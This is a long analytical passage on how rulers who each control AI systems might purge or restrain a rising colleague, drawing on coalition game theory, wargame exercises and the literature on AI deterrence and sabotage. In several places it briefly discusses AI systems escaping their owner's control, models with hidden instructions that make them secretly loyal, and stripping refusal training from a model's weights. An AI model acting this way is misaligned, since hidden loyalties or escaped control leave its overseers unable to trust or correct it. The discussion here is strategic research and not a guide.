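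*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it, and that this may lower the risk of preventive war. The paper also describes it as hard to imagine that a state would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States was willing to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. It suggests that a state might take such a risk again to stop a rival gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which it improved itself faster and faster.

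Disbelief is unlikely to stop co-rulers who have AI from acting on uncertain signs of a colleague's progress. B and C run their own systems and may have watched them replace most of their officials. If their own progress has been rapid, they will easily believe that A's has been faster. They could be just as wrong as a president who had never seen the technology, but they would be overestimating A's progress, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

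In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Karl Mueller disagree about which part of this is the real danger. Kreps thinks it is ambiguity, because in the years before AGI arrives, states can't tell how capable their rivals are or how they will react, and they assume the worst. She would therefore prefer development to be fast and fairly open, to shorten the uncertain period. Her historical example is the early nuclear era from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example supports her claim that uncertainty causes crises better than it supports a claim about preventive war, since neither country attacked the other.

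Debs and Monteiro's model suggests when Kreps would be right about co-rulers. Clearer information lets B deter A if A is free not to build, and reassures B when A isn't building. But if A's growth is automatic, B learns only how little time he has left. Miles Brundage, also in the collection, gives another reason to doubt the benefits of speed, since competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. A ruler racing through the uncertain period might lose control of his own systems or let someone steal them.

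Mueller thinks that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AI matter more for stability than how fast it actually progresses. The condition for a purge given earlier also depends on beliefs, because both *q* and Δ are B's estimates. If B thinks that A's programme will raise A's chance of winning by 0.5, when it would really raise it by 0.05, B may purge him over a programme that would have made little difference. Removing ambiguity would correct this error only if B learned both that the programme existed and how useful it would be in a fight. Perhaps nobody, including A, would know how useful it would be beforehand.

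A leader's beliefs can also make him less worried about a rival's success. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if it expected to be better at putting the technology to use. It would then prefer spying to sabotage, since sabotage would interrupt research it hoped to copy. Similarly, if B had a source inside A's laboratory, he could let A pay for the training run and then copy the model. This is one of the better reasons to expect B to leave A alone, but B would have to be confident that he would get his copy before A used the original against him.

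### Exercises and models of a crisis

RAND has also asked people to act out decisions of this kind. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Everyone saw the same scenario, so the exercises fit Mueller's view that beliefs matter a great deal. But the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their recommendations.

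The usual procedures help keep a state from acting on one person's theory about AI. Lawyers object, and a general asks how reliable the intelligence is. If AI systems that obey B have replaced the people who used to object, he has no such procedures and could order a purge within hours of a warning.

Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series began with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Co-rulers would face a worse version of this problem. If B's guard robots stop working one night, A, C or a foreign government may have disabled them, or a bad software update may be the cause. B has to decide which while he is unguarded, and if he blames A, any purge he considers would be as much preemptive as preventive.

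*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a series of mathematical games between rivals in the AGI race. Adding risks such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it could create conditions for cooperation. Loss of control would probably threaten co-rulers more directly than rival states, because a system that escaped A's control would already be on the power grid and networks that all three rulers use. That gives B a reason to work with A on safety, but it could also give him another reason to purge A.

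## Whether the other rulers can act together

So far B has acted for C as well, but C has his own drones and his own future to think about. When B asks him to help remove A, C has to consider what B will do afterward. If B is stronger than C, B may no longer need him.

### A coalition that can win and last

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; final version 2008) models this problem. Each ruler's power is a single number. Any coalition with more than half of the group's total power can always expel everyone else, and loses nothing in the fight. Expelled rulers get nothing and never return, while the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

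The rulers bargain in rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen ruler proposes a coalition, and its proposed members vote on it, with votes weighted by power. If the proposal passes, the coalition expels everyone else and the remaining rulers start again among themselves. This continues until no further change can pass. The rulers look ahead, so none will join a coalition that would expel him in the next round.

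A ruling coalition therefore has to be powerful enough to win, and it has to be self-enforcing. In a self-enforcing coalition, no subgroup is both able to expel the rest and self-enforcing itself. The definition sounds circular, but one can work it out from the smallest groups upwards:

1. A ruler on his own is stable, because there is nobody left to expel him.
2. In a pair, the more powerful ruler has more than half of the power and expels the other. A pair lasts only if the two are exactly equal.
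3. In a group of three, one ruler takes over if he is more powerful than the other two together. Otherwise any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two knows he would be next, so he refuses. The three stay together unless two of them are exactly equal and can outweigh the third.
4. For four or more, one checks every subgroup that has a majority in the same way.

If the whole group is self-enforcing, it stays as it is. If it isn't, the ruling coalition is the self-enforcing majority with the least total power. Its members prefer it because a ruler's share is larger when his partners are weaker. No rival majority can win without some of their votes, and those members would get less in the rival coalition.

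Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a group holds together because the smaller groups that could take over from it would themselves split, and they call this their key insight. They infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

### Why C might protect A

Suppose A has a power of 5, B has 4 and C has 3. This group is stable. Expelling a ruler takes more than half the total power of 12, and no ruler has that alone. B and C have 7 between them and could expel A today, but B would then expel C. If C instead joined A to expel B, A would then expel C.

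Now suppose everyone expects A to grow from 5 to 8 by next year while B and C stay where they are. A will then have 8 out of 15 and will rule alone. B and C together have the power to remove him now, and would do so if they were one side, but C gains nothing by helping. B will expel him this year if he helps, and A will expel him next year if he doesn't, so he may as well take his quarter of the prize for one more year. A therefore survives and becomes sole ruler.

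This reverses the result for two sides, where a large enough shift in power always led to a fight. B would like to promise C a share of power after the purge, but C has no more reason to believe him than B has to believe A's promise of restraint. A preventive purge therefore depends on a second promise, made among the purgers, which can fail for the same reason as A's.

In the model, A also never goes through a dangerous middle period. C's fear protects A as long as he has less than 7, and once he has more than 7 he doesn't need protection. B gains nothing by trying to frighten C with forecasts of A's growth, because C already agrees with them.

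### How much C has to trust B

C probably isn't certain that either colleague will betray him, and a little trust can change his decision. To calculate how much he needs, suppose a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the total power (the earlier contest function with *m* = 1). B and C together would then beat A with probability 7/12. Suppose also that a fight permanently destroys 10% of the prize and that C's discount factor is 0.9.

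If B and C win and B keeps his word, C gets 3/7 of what is left every year. If they lose or B cheats, C gets nothing. Helping B is therefore worth 2.25 times the chance that B keeps his word, measured in years of the whole prize. If C stays out, he gets 0.25 this year. After that, A might keep him on with a share of 3/11, which would be worth another 2.45 today.

If C is certain that A will expel him, he should help B as long as there is more than an 11% chance that B will keep his word. If C thinks there is an even chance that A will keep him on, that threshold rises to about 66%. If he fully trusts A, he should not help B, whatever B promises.

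So A only has to convince C, not B, and all C has to believe is that he is at least as safe with A as with B. A can start by being rude to B and generous to C. B will be trying to win C over in the same way.

B can also give C chips before the purge instead of only making a promise. Suppose he gives enough to make their power exactly equal, at 3.5 each. The pair would then be stable, and with 7 against 5 it could expel A. B would end up with half of the prize instead of a third. The transfer works when a promise doesn't because B can't easily take the chips back. Real rulers couldn't measure their power precisely enough to make it exactly equal, but they might not need to, since two evenly matched rulers have little to gain from a risky fight with each other. The bigger problem is that A may notice the transfer and strike first.

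### What happened in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* (Jandoc and Juarez, 2019) tested whether people think this far ahead. Volunteers played the game for money, with a $5 pot in most games and three players whose powers were 20, 35 and 45. These numbers have the same structure as 3, 4 and 5, so the theory predicts that all three players will stay together and split the pot.

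In almost every game, all three players formed a coalition together in no more than half of the outcomes, though this became more common as players gained experience. The two stronger players mostly proposed two-player coalitions, usually with the weakest player, who accepted only about half of the two-player coalitions others offered him.

Player 20 was right to be suspicious. The pay-off data in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* show that after a pair formed, the stronger partner took everything 70% to 100% of the time, depending on who had proposed the pair and to whom. When player 35 invited player 20 into a pair, player 20 earned an average of about $0.55 by accepting and about $0.77 by refusing, because all three players often stayed together after a refusal.

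Player 20 seems to have learned this. He proposed a coalition of all three 41% of the time in the early games and 76% of the time in later games. The players who could betray others had less reason to change. Player 35 earned an average of $2.84 when he proposed a pair with player 20, compared with $1.80 when he proposed that all three stay.

The experiment supports the claim that the stronger partner will usually betray the weaker one. It gives less support to the claim that fear of betrayal keeps a trio together, since many of the weakest players joined a pair anyway. Some of them may have expected fairness or hoped to build a reputation. Rulers who have survived years of palace politics are probably more careful than volunteers playing for $5, although they can also misjudge their friends. Also, no player's power grew during the experiment, so player 20 could refuse a pair without worrying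 that he would be crushed later.

### When a fourth ruler makes a purge possible

Suppose a fourth ruler, D, joins, and A has a power of 6, B 5, C 4 and D 3. The total is 18, so a coalition needs more than 9. B, C and D have 12 together, so they can expel A. The remaining three would then be stable, because none of them can rule alone and no pair would last.

Any three of these four rulers would make a stable majority. B, C and D form the ruling coalition because they have the smallest combined share of any three. B's share rises from 28% to 42%, C's from 22% to 33% and D's from 17% to 25%. Even D, the weakest, can safely help with the purge, because B and C will keep each other from expelling him.

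This isn't yet a preventive purge, because B, C and D get more without A and would expel him even if his systems never improved again. The more powerful a ruler is, the more his colleagues gain by dividing his share, so being the strongest member of a group can be a disadvantage.

Growth can change whom the rulers expel. Suppose A is instead the weakest of the four, with a power of 3, while B has 6, C has 5 and D has 4. If nobody were growing, A, C and D would expel B. But if A is going to reach 12 by next year, expelling B would leave C and D with a combined 9, too little to stop A from ruling alone. They do better to side with B and expel A now. B, C and D have 15 of the total power of 18, and with powers of 6, 5 and 4 they are stable afterwards.

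That purge is preventive. A is currently the weakest ruler, and the others remove him only because of how powerful they expect him to become. The original model doesn't include growth, but the purge follows from the same rule if the rulers look one year ahead.

Four rulers can therefore do what three can't, but larger groups aren't always more dangerous. If the rulers are nearly but not exactly equal in power, groups of three and seven are stable, while groups of two, four, five and six are not. In a group of five, three can expel the other two and form a stable group. In a group of seven, it takes at least four to expel anyone, and a group of four would soon fall apart.

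Real groups are surely less sensitive to head counts than this, because the pattern depends on everyone knowing exactly how powerful everyone else is and expecting the larger side to win every time. But real rulers probably still need a believable arrangement for what happens after the purge, which only some groups have.

### Who inherits the purged ruler's systems

So far, A's power has disappeared when he is purged. That may well happen to an arrested minister's authority, but data centres and drones remain. When B, C and D purge A, who had a power of 6, somebody will probably take over his machines, and this can break up an arrangement that would otherwise have lasted.

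The table starts from the case where B has 5, C has 4 and D has 3. It assumes that A's systems add their full power to whoever gets them.

| What happens to A's systems | B | C | D | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purge destroys them | 5 | 4 | 3 | Stable |
| B takes everything | 11 | 4 | 3 | B rules alone |
| C takes everything | 5 | 10 | 3 | C rules alone |
| D takes everything | 5 | 4 | 9 | Stable, but D has exactly half |
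| Each takes a third | 7 | 6 | 5 | Stable |
| They divide them so that all three end up equal | 6 | 6 | 6 | Any two expel the third |

If B takes all of A's systems, he has 11 out of 18 and can expel C and D. They can see this beforehand, so they will refuse to join the purge unless they are confident that he won't keep all of A's systems. An equal split gives B, C and D powers of 7, 6 and 5, which is stable. But somebody has to arrest A and hold his data centres that night, and if B's guards do both, C and D have only B's promise that he will split the systems.

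Surprisingly, the last row shows that making all the rulers equal is not safe, because two exactly equal rulers can trust each other and so can do without the third. Exact equality will never happen in practice. But if fighting each other would damage both and the result is uncertain, two roughly equal rulers might also trust each other enough to turn on a third.

Destroying A's systems is safer for C and D than fighting over them, but it wastes much of what the purge was meant to secure, so it raises *d*. B would also have to prove that he had destroyed them. C and D could watch him burn the drones, but they wouldn't know if he kept a copy of A's best model on a few disks.

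Being able to copy a model also helps, because the purgers don't have to divide it. Suppose half of A's power of 6 came from his models and half from his chips and drones. If B, C and D each take a copy of the models, and B also takes all the hardware, they end up with 11, 7 and 6. B has just under half of the total of 24, so the three are stable. (This somewhat overstates D's power, since a copied model is worth less to someone with few chips to run it on.) A purge over AI might therefore be easier to settle afterwards than a purge over an army, provided everyone gets the copy at the same time and A's systems will obey their new owners.

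Inheritance matters even when only two rulers are left and fights are uncertain. In the earlier example, B has power 4 and C has power 3 after they remove A, who had 5. If each ruler's chance of winning is proportional to his power, B would beat C 57% of the time. If a fight also destroys 10% of the prize, B can expect about 51% of it by fighting, less than the 57% he already has. The pair is stable under these assumptions. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, B would expel C at once, because the stronger side always wins and fighting destroys nothing.

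If B then takes over all of A's systems, his chance rises to 75%. This increase of 18 percentage points is more than the 11 that very patient rulers will tolerate, so C has a preventive reason to fight B before B gets A's machines working. B has become the new rising ruler, so the purge has recreated the problem it was supposed to solve. If B and C instead divide A's systems four to three, in proportion to what each already had, their chances stay the same and C has no such reason.

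The second promise is therefore nearly impossible to keep if one purger will inherit everything A had. It is much easier to keep if the purgers can split it up during the purge, or if the fight that removes A also destroys it.

### Fear of the next purge

In 2009 Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin argued that fear of further purges can preserve a junta. Members who dislike one another may still refuse to expel anyone, because each might be the second or third to go. This happened to Stalin's partners, who helped him remove Trotsky in the 1920s and were later purged themselves.

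Fear of a later purge prevents the first one only if it is felt by a ruler whose help the purgers need. In the trio where A, B and C have powers of 5, 4 and 3, B isn't afraid, because he would be the last one left. Only C is afraid, so he won't help B purge A, and B can't beat A without him. If B invented a way to beat A alone, C's fear would no longer protect anybody.

People outside the top group can also have an interest in keeping the current arrangement. Egorov and Sonin show in one of their examples that members of a wider oligarchy who aren't in power may prefer to keep the income they have rather than challenge the system. A's engineers and provincial governors might likewise refuse to help B, even if they disliked A, because they don't know what a new arrangement would leave them.

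This fear may not last. As the calculation of C's trust showed, a ruler who expects to be purged next year whatever happens has little to lose by gambling this year. Fear of the next purge restrains rulers most when the present arrangement seems likely to continue, and A's growth makes that seem unlikely.

### Leaving it to somebody else

With more rulers, B might find that they all want A stopped but are each reluctant to act first. A ruler who confronts A risks prison or death if he fails, while success makes all of A's colleagues safer, including those who did nothing. When several rulers are able to stop A, each can hope that another will.

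Political scientists have recently used this reasoning to explain how a dictator can gather power even though the people around him are strong enough to stop him. Strong elites, who are usually thought to restrain a dictator, may do so less well when there are many of them.

A simple game shows how the number matters. Suppose *n* rulers could each stop A alone. Acting costs a ruler *c*, and each ruler gains *b* if somebody acts. If there is only one such ruler and *b* is larger than *c*, he acts. If there are several and they can't coordinate, each acts with some probability. Let *s* be the probability that a given ruler stays out. Acting gives him *b* − *c* for certain, while staying out gives him *b*(1 − *s*ⁿ⁻¹), since somebody else may act. These are equal when:

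*s*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*

The probability that nobody acts is *s*ⁿ.

| Rulers who could stop A | Chance that a given ruler acts, *c*/*b* = 0.2 | Chance that nobody acts, *c*/*b* = 0.2 | Chance that nobody acts, *c*/*b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 25% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 35% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 46% |

The more rulers there are who could resist a purge, the less likely it is that any of them will. Most of this drop comes from adding the second and third rulers, who give the first an excuse to wait. The drop is much larger when a ruler has a lot to lose by acting, as a co-ruler usually does.

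The game assumes that one ruler is enough, so it doesn't fit the smallest groups well. In the trio, B and C can outweigh A only together. In the group with powers of 6, 5, 4 and 3, B and C have exactly half the total power, so they also need D. None of the weaker rulers in these groups can leave the work to the others, and their difficulty is trust. Leaving the work to somebody else becomes a serious problem in a group of ten or twenty, or in a small group where either of two rulers could cut off A's electricity alone.

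The record of dictatorships since 1946 is broadly consistent with this argument. Armies have attempted fewer coups to replace the leader where the ruling party was strong, and party officials have attempted fewer where the army was strong. Party officials have also been somewhat more likely to attempt one where the army relied on armoured vehicles, which are slow and clumsy in a coup, so the party could not expect the generals to remove the leader. But coup attempts are only a rough measure of resistance, because rulers who are content don't attempt them either. Researchers need statistical assumptions to distinguish content rulers from discontented ones who don't act.

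Distrust could produce much of the same pattern. A general might hold back because he fears the party will side with the leader, rather than because he hopes it will act. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) argues that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where he shares power widely. If B wants to protect the treasury and C wants to protect his province, they may both fear A but fail to agree on when to move or who should replace him.

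The two explanations suggest different remedies for B. If C is hoping that B will act first, B can tell C that he won't, and C may then have to act. If C is afraid that D will side with A, C needs some assurance that D won't. AI systems could help B contact everyone at once and rehearse a plan. That would help with the first problem, but less with the second, because D could still reveal even a perfectly coordinated plan to A.

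### When power keeps changing

Most of these coalition models are static. They treat the rulers' power as fixed and predict who remains once the expulsions end, so they leave out much of why the other rulers fear A's growth.

Jandoc and Juarez (2017) relaxed this assumption by letting winners gain power according to their share of the prize and letting losers join later coalitions. This is closer to the situation of rulers with AI, who can spend revenue on chips. According to a dissertation on the same problem, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, coalitions may then fail to be self-enforcing. Restoring stability requires restricting how power is distributed or which coalitions can form.

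How the rulers divide the prize therefore matters more. If they divide it in proportion to power and spend it equally well, their powers grow at the same rate. Powers of 5, 4 and 3 might become 10, 8 and 6, leaving the trio as stable as before. But if A gets twice as much AI capability from each unit of revenue as the others do, the same division slowly makes him sole ruler. To hold their relative power steady, B and C would have to keep cutting his share, and A would have to keep agreeing.

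The dissertation also found that the sharing rule may cause disagreement. In the group with powers of 6, 5, 4 and 3, proportional sharing makes A the natural target, because removing him leaves the most for everyone else. If survivors got equal shares, each member of any trio would receive a third. B and C would then gain as much by expelling D as by expelling A, so the sharing rule would give them no reason to prefer either target. A's growth could make him the target because the others would fear him most.

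Expelled rulers sometimes come back. Egorov and Sonin note that standard dynamic models of dictatorship, in which only the present situation matters, not how the rulers got there, can't account for violent comebacks or for threats that nobody carried out. If A escapes abroad with a copy of his best model, B and C still have a common enemy, which gives B a reason to keep C alive. Killing A would remove that reason, so C might prefer to exile him, even though B would be safer with A dead.

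C may also delay. If A's growth takes five years, C doesn't have to decide today whether to trust B. He may hope to become more powerful than B in the meantime, or to find a fourth ruler, D, who would make the survivors stable. But each year he waits, A's lead grows and the coalition against A needs more members. With A at 5, B and C are enough. When A reaches 8, they need at least one more ruler, with power above 1. If A reaches 12, the newcomer needs power above 5, which would make him stronger than either B or C and give them another ruler to worry about.

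## Ways to remove the motive without removing the ruler

B and C take a serious risk if they purge A, and A could lose everything, so all three would gain from an arrangement that made a purge unnecessary. The motive for a purge depends on how much stronger A is about to become, how much a purge would destroy, and how much A can credibly promise them. The arrangement has to change at least one of these while B and C are still strong enough to insist on it.

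A could first try paying B and C more to wait. In the first numerical example, fighting was worth five years of the prize to them, while waiting was worth at most 2.8, because A could pay them only out of that year's prize. If he also had savings abroad that a purge couldn't capture, he could sign over another 2.2 years' worth, and B and C would then do as well by waiting as by fighting. A would still be better off than after a fight. But the sum is huge, and B and C would have to keep it somewhere A's hackers could never reach.

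### Giving away chips

Fearon noted that a rising side might avoid an attack by giving away some of what is making it stronger. The obvious thing for A to give away is chips.

Suppose A has 10,000 chips, B and C have 15,000 between them, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the chips. A has ordered another 25,000, which would raise his chance from 0.4 to 0.7. If a purge destroys 10% of the prize, very patient rulers will tolerate a rise of up to 0.11. So A could let B and C have 10,000 of the new chips. Each side would end up with 25,000, and his chance would rise only to 0.5. (If B and C expect him to bargain hard later, he may have to give them 15,000, which keeps his chance at 0.4.)

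The timing is harder to get right than the amount. If A promises to hand over the 10,000 chips once the whole order has arrived, B and C have no reason to believe him. If he instead gives them the first 10,000 to arrive, they will have 25,000 against his 10,000, and his chance of winning will fall to 0.29 before climbing to 0.5 as the other chips arrive. That rise of 0.21 is far more than they will tolerate, so the gift would give them a reason to purge him at once.

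Ruler A could split each delivery instead. If the chips come in ten batches of 2,500 and B and C get 1,000 from each, neither side gets far ahead. But after the sixth batch, A could keep all the remaining chips and raise his chance by only 0.105, too little to make B and C fight. They can foresee this, so they would want the manufacturer to send their chips directly to them.

B can count chips and run test programs on them, so this kind of transfer is fairly easy to check. He also needs to know that A's engineers can't switch the chips off remotely, and that A hasn't ordered more.

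### Copying models

A could also give B and C copies of his best model and keep his own. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, gives a reason to think this would help. It argues that China would probably not lose its power just because the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier. The danger depends on the gap in capabilities, so China would probably be safe if its systems stayed nearly as good.

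A copy makes B equal to A only on the day B receives it. If A's capabilities double every four months and B's every six, as in the earlier example, A's chance of beating B rises from 50% to 67% within a year. If B gets a fresh copy every four months, that chance never rises above 56%. If the rulers are very patient, B would need a new copy about every seven months to keep A's chance below the point at which B would rather fight.

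A's promise to keep sending B copies is more believable than most of his promises. If A stopped after four months, his chance of winning would be on course to rise from 56% to 72% over the following year, so B would have a reason to fight while he was still strong enough to do it. This assumes that B has enough chips to run the copies.

B can test the model he gets, but he can't tell whether A has a better one. A could send him last year's system and say it was the latest. A could also hide instructions in the model. If B then used it in his own security forces, he would be installing one of the secretly loyal systems that Davidson and colleagues describe. B might use the model only for research, but then it would do little to protect him.

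The rulers could instead share one system and log in to it from their own ministries. No ruler would have a better model than the others, but whoever ran the data centre could lock the other two out in seconds.

### Caps on training and on weapons

The three could also agree to slow down. The condition for a purge depends only on relative strength, so a cap can allow progress as long as it stops A from improving faster than his colleagues. They could cap the computing power each ruler uses for training, or let A train whatever he likes but restrict what he installs in his drones and guard robots.

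A cap on weapons looks easier to check than a cap on training, since B can count robots. But A could load a better model into all of its robots in one night, so a weapons cap might only replace a gradual shift in power with a sudden one. A cap on training gives B more warning if a large training run takes weeks or months.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by requiring them to run on different hardware. A group of leading states and companies would enforce the standard, and companies would join to keep access to profitable markets. A, B and C could require a special chip in every guard robot, which would at least make it harder for A to convert office computers to military use. But a ruler has no comparable market to lose unless foreign suppliers refuse to sell to him.

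In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, Patell and Guest (2026) say that inspectors checking a cap on training must establish that the systems they can see lack the forbidden capabilities or won't use them, and that there are no other systems. The inspectors also have to keep checking, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests. A permitted model might also help build a successor that breaks the rules.

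A secret breach would be especially valuable if everyone else obeyed a complete freeze. Suppose A and B start out equal, and a hidden programme doubles A's capabilities in four months. If B has stood still, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. Without the freeze, B would also have improved, and A's chance would have risen to only 56%. The freeze therefore makes A's gain from the same four months of work about three times as large.

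In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary halt partly for this reason. They expect each side to keep developing AI for fear that the other is doing so secretly, particularly since armed forces want the most dangerous capabilities. But they think AI inspectors could eventually help. An AI system could read A's code and report only whether he had broken the rules, so B wouldn't learn how A's models work. The rulers would still have to agree on who should build the inspector. If B's engineers built it, A would suspect it of spying for B, and if A's did, B would have no reason to believe its reports.

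Chips that block forbidden work would make inspectors less important. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this hardware could take several years to develop, which is probably too long if A will pull ahead next year.

### Power sharing when institutions are weak

Dictators have often tried to reassure the people around them by giving them seats in a cabinet, party or parliament. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2022) distinguish sharing power from sharing only money. In a power-sharing deal, a ruler divides the spoils and also gives up enough power that breaking the deal would hurt him. Many oil-rich states on the Arabian Peninsula give citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. Meng and colleagues don't count this as sharing power, because it doesn't constrain the ruler.

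They also describe a model that closely resembles A's situation. A new dictator is weak at first and becomes stronger over time, so his rivals are tempted to stage a coup early. If he is weak enough, he has to share power to prevent one. Their example is Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, who took office without broad support. If the dictator is strong from the start, his rivals can't credibly threaten him, so he shares nothing. A would therefore have to make his concessions before he pulls ahead.

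Strong institutions can enforce a deal of this kind. After 1688, the English Parliament controlled military funding and approved budgets for only one year at a time, so the king had to keep coming back to it. Similarly, A, B and C could agree that each ruler's allocation of computing power expires every January unless the other two renew it.

But A can ignore the rule if he controls enough of the police. Meng and colleagues call this the Catch-22 of weak institutions. A ruler needs an institution to make his promise believable, but nobody believes the promise if the institution is weak. They cite a model by Powell in which a ruler offers a rival a permanent share of the budget and then secretly tries to stop the deal from taking effect. If the ruler is likely to succeed, the rival refuses the offer. In 2019, Sudan's military promised to hold elections within 39 months, but no institution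 was strong enough to make the promise believable.

A rival with his own weapons can enforce a deal when institutions can't. The Kurds in northern Iraq had their own militia, which made it harder for Baghdad to take back the autonomy it had granted them. But when the central government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used their government and militia to break away in practice. Meng and colleagues call this a threat-enhancing effect, because a rival can also attack with whatever he uses to defend his share.

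A might refuse to share power even if sharing it would keep him safe. In another model that Meng and colleagues describe, a dictator turns down a deal that would guarantee his survival because he would have to give up too much of the spoils. He prefers to take everything for as long as he can, although he knows he may have to fight eventually. A ruler who expected to be unbeatable within a year would be especially tempted to take this gamble.

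### Keys and vetoes inside the machines

AI systems might allow stronger institutions than written rules do. Suppose A's guard robots will leave their barracks only after two of the three rulers have entered a key. A can lock the doors of a parliament on his own, but he can't deploy the robots unless another ruler also enters a key.

A lock on A's robots would escape the Catch-22 if A had no way to remove it, but his engineers maintain the robots. Patell and Guest mention the locks that states put on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised firing. These locks restrain individuals within a military, but not the military as a whole. A's robots would need a lock that worked against the engineers who maintain them.

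The lock doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.4 to 0.7 if his engineers defeat the lock and will stay at 0.4 otherwise. If a purge destroys 10% of the prize, very patient rulers will tolerate up to a 37% chance that the engineers succeed at some point during the arrangement. If the engineers have a 10% chance of success each year, their cumulative chance will pass 37% in the fifth year.

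B and C can improve the odds by having their own engineers approve every software update, build the software from its source code and inspect robots at random. If they do this well, the keys are probably better than a written constitution. But the keys also give B and C a way into A's defences. B's engineers could slip in an update that kept A's robots in their barracks during a purge, so the threat-enhancing effect applies to software too.

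Keys can also give B and C more than A meant to concede. B might refuse to approve routine patrols until A gave him a ministry, then ask for another the following month. Meng and colleagues describe a similar snowball effect when institutions are strong and point out that a ruler who expects it may never make the first concession.

### Sabotage instead of a purge

B and C could leave A in office and sabotage his training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states do this to one another, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then launch open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems. They would consider bombing data centres only if all this failed.

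Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already close to this situation because AI projects are so hard to protect. A buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. The researchers want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, allow inspections and perhaps install joint off-switches.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object, in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state may see little reason to obey the threat, because it loses its AI programme whether it obeys or is attacked for refusing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that sabotage is useful even if it doesn't deter anyone, because it forces a rival to spend resources on defence and shows how seriously others take his project.

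The earlier example of a training programme that would raise A's chance of winning by 0.3 suggests that both are partly right. A would go ahead unless he expected sabotage to succeed more than about 81% of the time, so B and C might fail to deter him even if their sabotage usually worked. But if it works at least 63% of the time, the shift they expect is small enough to tolerate without purging him.

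If B and C have an 80% chance of stopping each attempt and A tries three times, A will get through at least once about half the time. Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to give states some years to agree on something more stable. They don't claim that it could work forever.

Rehman and colleagues also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's progress almost to the point of paranoia. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress reliably. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that the threat of attack might encourage a state to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before anyone attacked, it could then prevent the attack.

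Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates most of these dangers, since states would spy on each other and fear sudden breakthroughs anyway. They also think deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test where that threshold is. This reasonably answers the claim that sabotage requires a precise threshold. It is less convincing about mistakes, because a state ready to attack on a vague signal will sometimes attack when there is no real threat.

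Co-rulers have a reason to prefer sabotage that doesn't apply to states. C hesitates to help B purge A because C may be next. If B only ruins A's training run, A is still there to hold B in check, and C doesn't have to trust anyone's promise about what happens afterwards. B may not even need C's help if B controls the electricity.

The same attack that weakens the preventive motive of B and C could frighten A into a preemptive purge of his own. His data centres may run his guards as well as his research, so if they fail, he can't tell whether B wants to delay a model or arrest him. Successful sabotage also slows his growth, which gives him less reason to wait. In the earlier example with slow growth and a small first-strike advantage, A would strike first only if he thought B was more likely than not to attack him. If sabotage cut his expected growth from 0.08 to 0.02, a 20% chance would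 be enough.

The rulers could reduce this danger by keeping research and security on separate computers. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly propose that states build large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one wouldn't endanger the population. If A trained his models at a remote site and his guards ran on machines in his compound, B could damage the training site without touching the guards' machines. A might also agree more readily to inspections if the alternative was another ruined training run.

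### Making B and C harder to remove

B and C could let A's systems improve but make those systems less useful against B and C. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends that the United States build this kind of resilience instead of threatening sabotage, and formally promise not to attack Chinese AI projects. States would disperse, conceal and harden their AI systems and keep the ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's new capabilities without trying to slow progress towards them.

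For B, this could mean loyal human guards, robots with no network connection and forces in a distant province. In the contest function, such measures lower the exponent *m*, which determines how much a lead in capability counts. In the earlier example, lowering *m* from 1 to 0.5 stopped very patient rulers from fighting over the first year's shift, but not over two years of growth, so B would have to keep improving his defences or use the time to find another solution.

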